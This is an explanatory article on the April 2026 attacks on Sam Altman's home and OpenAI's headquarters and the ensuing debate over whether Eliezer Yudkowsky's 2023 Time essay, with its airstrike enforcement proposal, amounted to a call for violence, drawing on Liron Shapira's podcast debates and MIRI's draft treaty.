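# Did warnings of AI extinction incite the April 2026 attacks on Sam Altman? The debate over rhetoric and violence

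## The April 2026 attacks and the dispute that followed

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who, prosecutors say, had written that AI threatened humanity with extinction. Two days later a gun went off near the house. Within the week people were arguing over whether those who warn of an AI catastrophe had helped cause the violence. Much of the argument was about the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and an essay he had published in *Time* three years earlier.

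### The people and the terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers and campaigners think that advanced AI poses one, because its makers may be unable to control a system more capable than they are. A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has put his at about 50 percent and "creeping up".

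Anyone who gives a figure that high is likely to be called an "AI doomer", a common and often hostile term for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Shapira uses the term without embarrassment but says Yudkowsky hates it. AI safety advocates are a wider group who campaign or work to reduce dangers from AI, and many of them think extinction is unlikely.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has warned about uncontrollable AI for some two decades. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile reply to the book from the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no standard argument for critics to answer.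 His prominence helps explain why people who accuse the whole movement so often end up accusing him.

Two of Yudkowsky's accusers matter most here because each argued the case at length with Shapira. John Alioto accuses him of violent rhetoric, meaning language that refers to or favors the use of force, and bases the charge on the *Time* essay. Steven Balik objects more broadly to rhetoric that he thinks has been escalating. He calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", a word that Shapira asked him to explain on the show.

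Three of the campaign groups have similar names but are separate organizations. PauseAI campaigns peacefully to halt development of the most advanced AI. In *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, Shapira introduced Elmore as the executive director of PauseAI US. StopAI uses civil disobedience against AI companies.

### The fire and the arrest

*Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) that opened the federal case, gives the most detailed official account of 10 April. Villalobos wrote that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit incendiary device at two neighboring houses Altman owns, set fire to the top of a driveway gate and fled. At about 5:00 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco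 police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of fuel, a lighter and a document that attacked AI companies and listed executives and investors by name.

Nobody was injured at either place. Early news reports put the two incidents slightly closer together than the FBI did. The Associated Press, in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), reported that the fire happened at about 4 a.m. and the incident at the headquarters, three miles away, less than an hour later. The FBI's times put them 83 minutes apart.

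These are all allegations. A statement of this kind only has to show probable cause, and Villalobos wrote that it left out facts not needed for that purpose. It includes surveillance images from both places that, in the agent's view, appear to show the same man.

State and federal prosecutors both announced charges on Monday 13 April. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists the two initial federal charges. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries five to 20 years in prison. Possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten years, and applies here because the federal statute counts incendiary devices as firearms.

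The attempted murder charges are part of the state case. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven charges, eight relating to the house and three to the headquarters. The house charges are two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, arson of the gate, and four offenses of possessing or setting off an incendiary or destructive device. The headquarters charges are attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance, and attempted arson of an occupied building. According to the Associated Press, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins alleged that Moreno-Gama had tried to kill both Altman and a security guard at the house, and said the penalties range from 19 years to life.

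Neither set of initial charges includes a terrorism offense. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said in his office's announcement that prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. Police thought he might have had help, and in June they were looking for a woman who had called his hotel on his behalf (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). No verdict appears to have been reported since, and he is presumed innocent.

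### The gunshot of 12 April

The events two days after the fire are much less clear. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes "possible shots fired" and a car with two occupants that had driven past a residence at around that time. Officers traced the car, arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, and seized three guns from the place where they found the pair. They booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm. The department did not mention Altman.

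Reporters linked the shooting to Altman. SFist's *Two arrested in shooting near Sam Altman's home following separate firebomb attack* (2026), citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reported that a passenger fired a single round as the car passed Altman's property. The *Standard* relied on a police report that put the shot at 1:40 a.m., more than an hour before the time the department gave for its officers' response.

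The headlines then claimed more than was known. Emily Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, for ABC News, also said that nobody knew whether the pair had deliberately targeted the home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, opened by saying that the home had come under attack twice in three days, but acknowledged two paragraphs later that the pair's target was unclear. Axios, in *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, called the gunshot a second attack without qualification. The Next Web (2026) reported only that a gun was fired near the house.

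OpenAI had good reason to take any threat to its chief executive seriously, but its spokesperson told Fox News (2026) on the morning of 13 April that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. Police booked the pair for negligent discharge, which is consistent with that statement. Under California law, negligent discharge means firing a gun on purpose in a grossly careless way that could hurt someone, and it requires no target. Maliciously shooting at an inhabited house is a separate and more serious crime.

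A booking lists only the police's initial allegations, which prosecutors may change or drop. Fox News wrote that the two had been "charged", but the police announced only that they had been booked. No later report of a charging decision, plea, dismissal or verdict has surfaced.

The phrase "attacks on Altman" is therefore accurate for 10 April only if it covers both the house and the company's headquarters, and if prosecutors are right about what happened. For 12 April, it is based on the location of the shot and on some headlines. Some of the later blame still assumed that Altman was the target that day. Roon, a widely read pseudonymous commentator on AI, suggested that news reports of the fire had contributed to the second incident by printing Altman's address. That could be true only if the people in the car had come for Altman, and no public evidence shows that they had. The gunshot also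 adds nothing to the case against AI safety advocates, since nobody has tied either suspect to a view about AI.

### How the blame spread

The dispute took about a week to find its shape.

- 10 April: Altman published a blog post within hours of the fire and asked for calmer rhetoric. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has issued grave warnings about AI, condemned the violence.
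- 13 April: The charges made the alleged motive public. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) went out with the words "AI doomer" in its headline. The chat service Discord banned Moreno-Gama, who had posted on PauseAI's forum there but, by PauseAI's account, held no role in the group.
- 14 April: Prominent people in technology were openly blaming the movement, and others were blaming the AI industry or the press.
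- 16 April: Shapira released his debate with Balik, under the question whether AI doomers are "calling for violence".
- 18 April: Shapira released his debate with Alioto, on whether Yudkowsky really had called for it. Both dates come from the listings of the podcast directory Play Podcasts.

*AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), an episode of the podcast The AI Daily Brief, summarised the dispute on 14 April, by which time the sides had already formed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that those who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility for what their followers do. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought extinction arguments were prone to incite violence because they were made with such certainty, and he doubted that the movement's leaders really wanted to prevent violence when they condemned it. The journalist Jordan Schachtel, in an essay for his newsletter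 Dossier titled *AI doomers built a radical ideology*, traced the danger to the ethics that he thinks most AI safety advocates hold.

Andrew Critch is harder to place among these critics because he is an AI safety researcher himself. He questioned the value of amateurs repeating the warnings, without disputing the warnings themselves. He argued that experts are already talking about the risks, so activism by non-experts now adds little, while the harm it does through violent outbreaks has become large. A person could accept this argument and still think the warnings are entirely true.

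Casey Newton, of the technology newsletter Platformer, pointed to the AI companies, whose own leaders had spent years telling the public that AI was imminent and dangerous. The AI Daily Brief's host thought the dispute was beside the point and attributed the violence to economic fear and a sense of inequality. A shooting that same month lends this view some support. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers", with no mention of human extinction. The shooting is fair evidence that hostility to AI can turn violent without warnings of extinction, but it isn't evidence of what motivated the man arrested in San Francisco.

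By the time of Shapira's debates, the dispute had narrowed from a movement to a single text, Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* essay, which took up much of both conversations. In it, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems and was willing to see the halt enforced by airstrike. Shapira told Alioto that he had the same kind of policy in mind, a democratically adopted treaty with force against a violator as the last resort. He did not accept that this amounted to calling for violence. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position, so the two disagreed about what the essay proposes as well as whether it should be described as a call for violence.

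### What the word "incited" runs together

Under US law, incitement covers only speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In everyday use, the word can mean any speech that stirs people to violence. Andreessen invoked both senses when he alleged moral and legal responsibility, and he assumed that the suspect was a follower of the people he blamed.

That charge combines several disputes that call for different evidence. One is whether Yudkowsky and others were calling for violence when they proposed an enforced treaty, which can be judged by reading what they said. Another is what their words imply, which is a matter of argument. Schachtel asks why someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, and who judges actions by their results, would stop at petitions. The strength of that question doesn't depend on whether anyone threw something at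 Altman's gate.

What influenced Moreno-Gama is a question of fact about what he read, whom he talked to, and his state of mind. A trial may reveal some of this. He may have known the *Time* essay well or never opened it, but neither would change what the essay means.

Proof that the warnings influenced the attacks would not settle who was responsible. A reader can draw a violent conclusion from a peaceful argument, even one the author rejects, and people disagree about how far the author should have foreseen this. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, said in a 13 April interview that it was not appropriate to blame the AI safety community for the incidents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Covarrubias added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that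 the community should therefore work actively to prevent radicalization.

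## Whether Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes was a call for violence

*Time* published Yudkowsky's essay on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. An open letter published the same day called for AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky had refused to sign it. He wrote that a short pause was better than none but that its proposal did not go far enough, because he expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. The sentence about airstrikes comes near the end of the essay, in a list of measures he thought humanity needed to survive.

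### What Yudkowsky proposed

The list starts with a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that turn data into a model. It would have no end date and no exception for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on biology problems, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated anything. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train the most powerful models, and to cap the computing power anyone may use for training. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Countries would immediately make agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and they would track every GPU sold.

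Yudkowsky then turned to enforcement. If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he called for diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

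Yudkowsky was plainly writing about what governments should do, since private readers can't order airstrikes. But the country in his example never signed the agreement, so it has broken no promise. The word "rogue" makes this easy to miss, and much of the later argument got it wrong. The strike would also come early, when the country builds the cluster and perhaps before it has trained anything. Yudkowsky didn't say who would order the strike, how good the intelligence would have to be, whether sanctions would come first, or what would happen to the people who work in the building.

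### How others read it, in 2023 and again in 2026

Hostile readers shortened Yudkowsky's sentence. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* said that he had shifted the public debate "in the direction of violence". Its headline leaves out the treaty, the condition and the governments, and keeps only a command that anyone could take as addressed to them.

In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar began in the same spirit, complaining that doomers "want to start blowing up stuff". His other objections are better, and would count against the proposal even if Yudkowsky had never mentioned airstrikes. He thought it mad to risk a real nuclear war to avoid a theoretical catastrophe. He also argued that no government could enforce the moratorium without a police state, because inspectors would have to watch every data center and chip factory, and eventually anyone who used a lot of electricity.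 He preferred the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed to limit their own research on recombinant DNA.

Marc Andreessen made the sentence part of a broader accusation against the AI safety movement. In June 2023 he published an essay that attacked "doomer" arguments for limits on AI as an irrational moral panic (Fortune, 2023). According to the summary in Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he called the movement an apocalypse cult and gave airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war as examples of its extreme beliefs. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, his debate with Alioto, Shapira recalled Andreessen and others posting in 2023 that Yudkowsky was calling for violence.

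In 2023, Andreessen objected to what a movement wanted governments to do to data centers abroad. After the fire at Altman's house in April 2026, he held the movement's preachers responsible for what their followers did, The AI Daily Brief reported. The *Time* essay is decent evidence for the first charge once the missing conditions are restored, but it is poor evidence for the second because nothing in it invites followers to commit such attacks.

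Some of the alarm came from people much closer to Yudkowsky. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. A commenter on its online forum wrote that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and that it was time to take the warnings against "naive utilitarianism" seriously. The comment describes Yudkowsky's proposal accurately but doesn't say whether it amounts to violence.

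### Yudkowsky's explanations

Yudkowsky answered within two days, in notes included in the forum's copy of the essay. In the first, dated 30 March, he accepted that his proposal rested on force but argued that every law does. People who defy a law go to jail, and somebody may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works may need sanctions that starve families, or a war. He wrote that he had learned from George Orwell not to hide the harm a policy involves behind euphemisms. He had stated that harm partly so that others could argue it was too great. But he thought that calling the proposal "violence" misused the word. People who oppose violence don't usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that all taxation should end. He argued that in ordinary speech the word often distinguishes unlawful force from lawful force.

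Yudkowsky wrote in that note that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. So he didn't rely on the defense others have offered for him, that the airstrike would probably never happen.

In his note of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone and that he supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he called a plan to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He also considered being willing to do so essential, because he thought a plan that relied on every country joining voluntarily could never work. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished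 Iraqi reactor.

A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* made probably the most useful reply. The commenter knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-signatory that hasn't attacked first. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb the Osirak reactor but didn't consider the raid a precedent, because no treaty had authorized it and it broke international law. The commenter called it a quibble whether Yudkowsky's plan was an act of violence, and objected that the plan would license force in a way no treaty had before. Governments, the commenter argued, had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing to bomb anyone who seemed to have a reactor.

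Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force clearly separates him from anyone who attacks a house. It is a much weaker defense of the airstrike, because it is unclear whether bombing a country that has not signed a treaty or attacked anyone would be lawful.

After the fire, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he put less weight on lawfulness and more on whether people can predict force. He argued that people can predict and avoid a decent state's force, for example by paying their taxes, but can't be sure of avoiding a bandit's. On this account, a treaty with a published penalty is quite unlike a firebomb, because a government knows exactly how to avoid an airstrike. He added that he did not want Sam Altman to fear "fire in the night", or anything else except the law.

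This version holds up better for non-signatories, because a country can learn the rule and avoid breaking it without having agreed to it. But predictability alone doesn't give a coalition the right to make rules for everyone else, since a protection racket can publish its rules too. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states are always the predictable party. The commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament used force against a king who was breaking the established rules.

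The 2026 essay also explains why Yudkowsky had named airstrikes. He wanted readers to understand that this treaty, unlike some, would be enforced, and he expected critics to call him naive if he left enforcement out. Above all, he thought vague threats start wars. Hitler misjudged Britain over Poland in 1939, and Saddam Hussein misjudged the United States over Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center, Yudkowsky wanted the United States and China to tell it plainly, before anything happened, that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons.

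Yudkowsky accused some opponents of inventing quotations, in particular that he had called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. "Bombing" distorts what he wrote, which concerned a conditional strike by states. "Nuking" also misstates the *Time* essay, but it has some basis in an earlier interview, part of which a commenter reproduced. In it, Yudkowsky imagined how a worldwide ban might hold even against North Korea, and spoke of the United States and China signing a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another commenter showed that he had since withdrawn the remark and apologized for it, saying he had been speaking off the cuff and describing an end state, with no policy in mind.

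### How his institute words it now

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since drafted the proposal as a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those using more than 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

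In the main text, countries enforce the agreement first through diplomacy and sanctions, and may then turn to "other means at their disposal". Article XII of the draft treaty in the appendix is more explicit. It permits "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware. A state may take them on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

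The article has limits that Yudkowsky's essay lacked. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves a large exception. The Executive Council that governs the treaty reviews each action and can act against a state that went too far.

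In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They chose to be explicit because deterrence depends on clarity, as Yudkowsky had argued, and because a treaty can put conditions only on force that it openly mentions, a reason he hadn't given in *Time*. They still name airstrikes as a last resort. They cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter as the legal basis, and argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act first. Lawyers have long disputed how far that right extends before an attack has begun, so the draft doesn't resolve the commenter's objection about non-signatories.

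### Alioto's case

John Alioto, an independent AI engineer, accepted Shapira's open invitation to argue that people worried about extinction had in some way called for violence. His charge was narrower than Andreessen's. He began by saying it made no sense to hold Shapira culpable for another person's crime, and later said the same of Yudkowsky more than once. He spent part of the hour attacking Shapira's P(doom) and the rest on Yudkowsky's words in *Time*.

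His simplest argument was that an airstrike is violent. "People work in data centers," he told Shapira, so recommending bombing one is violent rhetoric, whatever the reason. Shapira agreed that an actual strike would be violence but denied that this made the whole proposal a call for violence.

Alioto at one point insisted that he was alleging only violent rhetoric, not a call for violence. He later said that the sentence was a call for violence, because a call is an appeal and Yudkowsky was appealing for violent action. But he added that the action might be entirely lawful and morally justified, and that Yudkowsky had never called for vigilante justice or for an attack on anyone's home. A person could therefore accept the whole accusation and still think Yudkowsky had done nothing wrong.

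Alioto's criticism of what Yudkowsky left out was stronger. When Shapira described the target as somebody who breaks the treaty, Alioto interrupted, "You don't get 'breaks the treaty.'" A country that never signed can't break it. He imagined France staying out and the coalition bombing Paris over a data center that might only be streaming video games. He also imagined a strike on a data center under the Kremlin. He found no exception for allies or civilians, and no requirement that the coalition vote before one member acted on its own intelligence.

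Alioto was correct about the non-signatories, as Yudkowsky had confirmed in March 2023. His video game example is weaker. Yudkowsky described the clusters he had in mind as the ones where companies refine the most powerful AIs, though a government relying on intelligence could mistake another cluster for one of these. On the vote, Alioto treated Yudkowsky's silence as permission for one country to act alone, but Yudkowsky wrote of "allied nuclear countries" and never said that one of them could do so. This complaint fits MIRI's later and more careful draft better than it fits the essay. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling from the Executive Council, but Article XII of their draft lets a single state strike first and face review afterward.

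Alioto also objected to the timing. Shapira asked him whether the essay would still be violent rhetoric if world leaders had read it, found it convincing and voted unanimously at the United Nations for a treaty with airstrikes as the final penalty. Alioto said it would, because Yudkowsky wrote it in 2023, when there was no treaty and no emergency. He said Yudkowsky should have taken such language to presidents in private. But every proposal for a law comes before the law. If the lack of a treaty were enough to make the essay violent rhetoric, publicly proposing an armed coast guard would be violent rhetoric too. Alioto's answer therefore depends on his belief that there was no emergency, and Yudkowsky wrote the essay because he thought there was one.

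Alioto's last argument was that Yudkowsky should have foreseen the misreading. He said that people who can trace a path from today's AI to the end of the world ought to be able to trace the far shorter one from talk of airstrikes to somebody getting hurt. He returned to this several times, and it does count against any claim that such a reaction was unthinkable. Still, the misreading requires someone to read a policy for air forces and decide to act by himself. Alioto said that such a misreading "has actually occurred", but near the end of the hour he also said that he didn't know what the accused man believed. Without knowing what the man read and how he understood it, Alioto's claim that a misreading occurred is a guess.

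On tactics, Alioto advised Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, who argued publicly against nuclear weapons for years, and not like the Weather Underground, which bombed the US Capitol. Alioto thought the bombers were also against nuclear weapons, but they were protesting the war in Laos. Violent language, Alioto said, "hurts your position". Shapira replied that this was outside what he wanted to argue about, and he had a point, because a sentence can be bad for a movement without being a call for violence.

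### Shapira's case

Shapira saw several possible outcomes of the proposal. In the one he thought most realistic, all the major AI powers sign the treaty, nobody dares to build a forbidden data center, and the peace holds. In another, somebody defies the treaty, ignores every warning and finally faces an airstrike. He thought it actively misleading to describe the whole proposal by that outcome. In his view, critics had treated the airstrike as the main point when it was a caveat to the treaty.

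This description of the essay is about half right. Yudkowsky spent most of his list on the moratorium and gave airstrikes part of one sentence. But he followed that sentence with a paragraph about accepting some risk of nuclear war, so "asterisk" understates the passage. He had also declined to put much weight on the difference between threatening force and using it, which Shapira's argument depends on.

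Shapira's other main argument was that all enforced law has the same structure. His example was CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If nearly every country voted to ban them and one refused, he argued, the others would start with sanctions. Alioto called this a straw man and wouldn't discuss it, though the real case supports his position. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it but doesn't provide for bombing their factories.

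The comparison with law works well inside a country, where a statute binds everyone whether they voted for it or not, and police may ultimately use force against those who resist. It works fairly well for states that sign a treaty and accept its penalties, but it does not work for states that never joined. Shapira wrote in his introduction to the episode that violence as a last resort is "just standard for any governance proposal". That is wrong for airstrikes on non-signatories, which Yudkowsky himself had called extraordinary.

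He gave a better explanation of why Yudkowsky hadn't asked for something gentler. In his hypothetical, the United Nations bans frontier training and penalizes offending countries a billion dollars a year. Some government gladly pays, lets its companies build a superintelligence, and everyone dies. Alioto called this "absolutely reasonable" and agreed that a penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

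The penalty doesn't necessarily have to be military. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, quotes Yudkowsky's sentence as an example of very strong enforcement. It argues that states might not need such enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough" once leaders understood that the race endangered all of them. This assumes that governments behave rationally and see the danger in the same way, but Yudkowsky's example is a government that doesn't.

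### The armed guard

Shapira then tested Alioto's definition with a hypothetical case in which a guard shoots someone who is trying to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam. Shapira asked whether supporting a policy of shooting intruders who get within reach of such a place is violent rhetoric.

Alioto said yes, and added that it was justified. He said that violence is violence whatever the reasons for it, and that Shapira was confusing the two. When Shapira asked about laws that carry the death penalty, Alioto said they counted too, but that a law enforced by parking tickets did not.

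This is a consistent way to use the words, as Shapira admitted. But by Alioto's standard, anyone who wants armed guards at a nuclear plant is using violent rhetoric, and so is every legislator who votes for capital punishment. The label therefore can't by itself show that Yudkowsky did something wrong, yet Alioto kept using it as though it could. He said that violent rhetoric has "zero value" and that people should avoid it, though he had just approved of the guards. To hold both views, he would need to explain why the guards are justified and the airstrike isn't, which would mean arguing about the policy.

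Shapira's argument had problems too. When Alioto asked whether the *Time* sentence was "violence in words", Shapira said no, because the force would be legal. Alioto pointed out that he hadn't asked whether it was legal. Shapira was defining violence to exclude force he approved of. Pressed further, he agreed that if every call for an enforced law counted as violence, this one did too, though he thought that a "pathological" way to define the term.

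The guard's case is also easier to defend than the one in *Time*. The man at the dam is trespassing with a bomb in a country whose law forbids it, while a government that builds a data center on its own soil has crossed no border and broken no law that binds it. The two cases are alike only if a superintelligence built there would kill everyone, including people in other countries. Otherwise, the coalition would be bombing an ordinary building. The analogy therefore persuades only people who already share Yudkowsky's fear, and Alioto did not share it.

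### "Sufficient enforcement"

Shapira also asked how Alioto would have judged the sentence if Yudkowsky had left out the airstrike and instead asked governments to be willing to use "sufficient enforcement". Alioto said it would no longer have been a call for violence, even with the same consequences, and that he would agree with Yudkowsky. He accepted that "sufficient enforcement" could cover military action, and he would even have accepted the wording "up to and including military intervention".

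That was a large concession, and Shapira hadn't expected it. Alioto was willing to support the kind of treaty Shapira wanted, backed by armed force, as long as nobody wrote the word "airstrike" in a magazine. The concession also undid Alioto's simplest argument, that a sentence is a call for violence if it mentions violence, because that would apply equally to "military intervention."

When Shapira put this to him, Alioto shifted his objection to "unilateral" action with no exceptions for allies or civilians. But the new wording, "sufficient enforcement," contains no exceptions either. It would also permit a strike on Paris, and would give Paris less warning. Alioto explained that the phrase made him picture a broad coalition deciding at the time what was appropriate, perhaps only a phone call. He was reading the vague phrase more generously than the specific one. If the missing limits bothered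 him, the remedy was to write them down, as Scher and colleagues later did.

Shapira took the test to show that the two phrases differed only in explicitness. If both allow an airstrike, he couldn't see why one should be an outrage and the other acceptable. But people respond to the image a phrase evokes as well as the policy it describes, and nobody would have written a headline about bombing data centers if Yudkowsky had asked for sufficient enforcement. Shapira partly conceded this in his closing statement, saying he had once thought that critics who shouted "violence" were being dishonest but now believed they really did see a huge difference between the two phrases.

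Yudkowsky sees one too, and it's why he chose the blunter phrase. A threat deters a government only if the government understands it, and voters need to know a policy's possible consequences to judge it. Alioto was worried about the millions of other people who might see the same sentence, a few of them unstable. Both worries are reasonable, and they concern different audiences. A treaty text with an enforcement article would reach the governments, but none existed in 2023, and *Time* had given Yudkowsky one day to write his essay.

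### What was about words and what wasn't

The dispute over whether the sentence was "a call for violence" is mostly about words. Alioto and Shapira agreed that an airstrike is violent, that Yudkowsky proposed one only as an act of governments, and that he hadn't asked any private person to hurt anyone. Alioto applies the phrase to any appeal for force, while Shapira reserves it for appeals for force outside the law. Both usages are coherent, but Alioto's was less clear in April 2026. Days after a firebombing, a listener who heard that Yudkowsky had called for violence would naturally have thought of firebombs, which Alioto took care to say he didn't mean. It would be more accurate to say that Yudkowsky urged governments to be ready to use military force, including against countries that hadn't joined any agreement.

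The real disagreement is over the second half of that description, and Shapira conceded part of it. In response to Alioto's example of Paris, he imagined only the United States and China making a treaty and then bombing France or Russia for ignoring it. He said that would hardly be an international treaty. He was sympathetic to calling the scenario "internationally lawless" and somewhat agreed that it would be excessively violent. He said Alioto's complaint was "totally valid" if it was that Yudkowsky should have insisted on many signatories.

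He may not have realized how much he was conceding. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty initially has two members, the United States and China, which can amend the treaty on their own. Scher and colleagues want every country to join and expect nearly all to do so, but they also write that a coalition led by those two would be strong enough to suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere. Yudkowsky was just as clear in 2023 that the plan must work even if Russia refused to take part.

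Shapira was therefore defending a milder proposal than the one in *Time*. He wanted broad consent first, and force only against those who then defied it. Alioto disliked the language but said he could accept military enforcement by a broad coalition. The two ended up closer to each other than either was to Yudkowsky on when a government may bomb a data center in another country.

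## Steven Balik's charge that the movement's rhetoric escalates into violence

Two days before Alioto's debate, Shapira released one with Steven Balik, whose complaint was about much more than a single essay. Balik is a data engineer and an activist short seller, an investor who bets that a company's shares will fall and publishes the reasons. Shapira (2026), in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence”?*, introduced him as a writer popular with venture capitalists and hedge funds. The two debated whether people like Yudkowsky were at fault for the attacks on Altman.

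### The debate of 16 April

Balik gave his opening position within the first few minutes, then discussed Yudkowsky together with "escalating rhetoric" and the Zizians, a small group that broke away from Yudkowsky's intellectual circle and that prosecutors have linked to several killings. He was talking about where a whole way of speaking leads, whereas Alioto's case would depend entirely on the words in *Time*.

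Shapira's published outline of the 52-minute episode lists its topics but not Balik's answers. It shows that Balik raised the Zizians in this context, but not how he thought the rhetoric had produced them. The two men also spent almost seven minutes on who was responsible for the violence, but the outline doesn't show how Balik assigned blame.

Balik discussed his name for Yudkowsky, "esoterrorist", for less than two minutes near the end. He had put "esoterrorism" in the title of an essay in October 2025, six months before the fire, so he didn't coin the term in response to it. On its face, the word joins "esoteric" and "terrorist" and suggests someone who spreads fear through ideas that only initiates understand. If that is what Balik means, the word is a poor fit for an essay in a mass-market magazine. It better fits some of Yudkowsky's more obscure philosophy, which is part of the story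 of the Zizians.

The longest part of the conversation, nearly 15 minutes, was an "ideological Turing test", the economist Bryan Caplan's term for stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's side would accept it. Shapira tried this with Balik's view and, according to his own outline, passed. The two then spent about a minute on common ground and ended by discussing how to calm the situation.

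In the written position he published with the Alioto debate, Shapira agreed that doomers act as though extinction were an urgent risk. He denied that they call for "lawless violence", his term for force that private people use outside the law. His denial doesn't answer critics who think alarm escalates into violence even when nobody calls for it, and his agreement that doomers treat the risk as urgent concedes part of their argument.

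### How alarm might turn into violence

The general claim is that a movement whose members think everyone may die tends to admire whoever sounds most alarmed. A member who proposes a modest remedy can look as if he doesn't really believe in the danger, so the language gets harsher. When petitions and protests fail to stop anything, a few people leave or the others throw them out. They then talk mostly to each other, with no moderates to restrain them, and eventually one of them turns to violence, which may sincerely horrify the movement's leaders.

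Other critics made versions of this charge after the fire. Dossier declared that the movement had "spawned a new wave of political violence", and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed "AI doom rhetoric" in its subtitle. The evidence for a wave was thin. Dossier opened with two incidents in a single weekend, and nobody has tied the second, the gunshot of 12 April, to any view about AI. By the time Gizmodo published *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, the police had released both suspects in the shooting and were still investigating.

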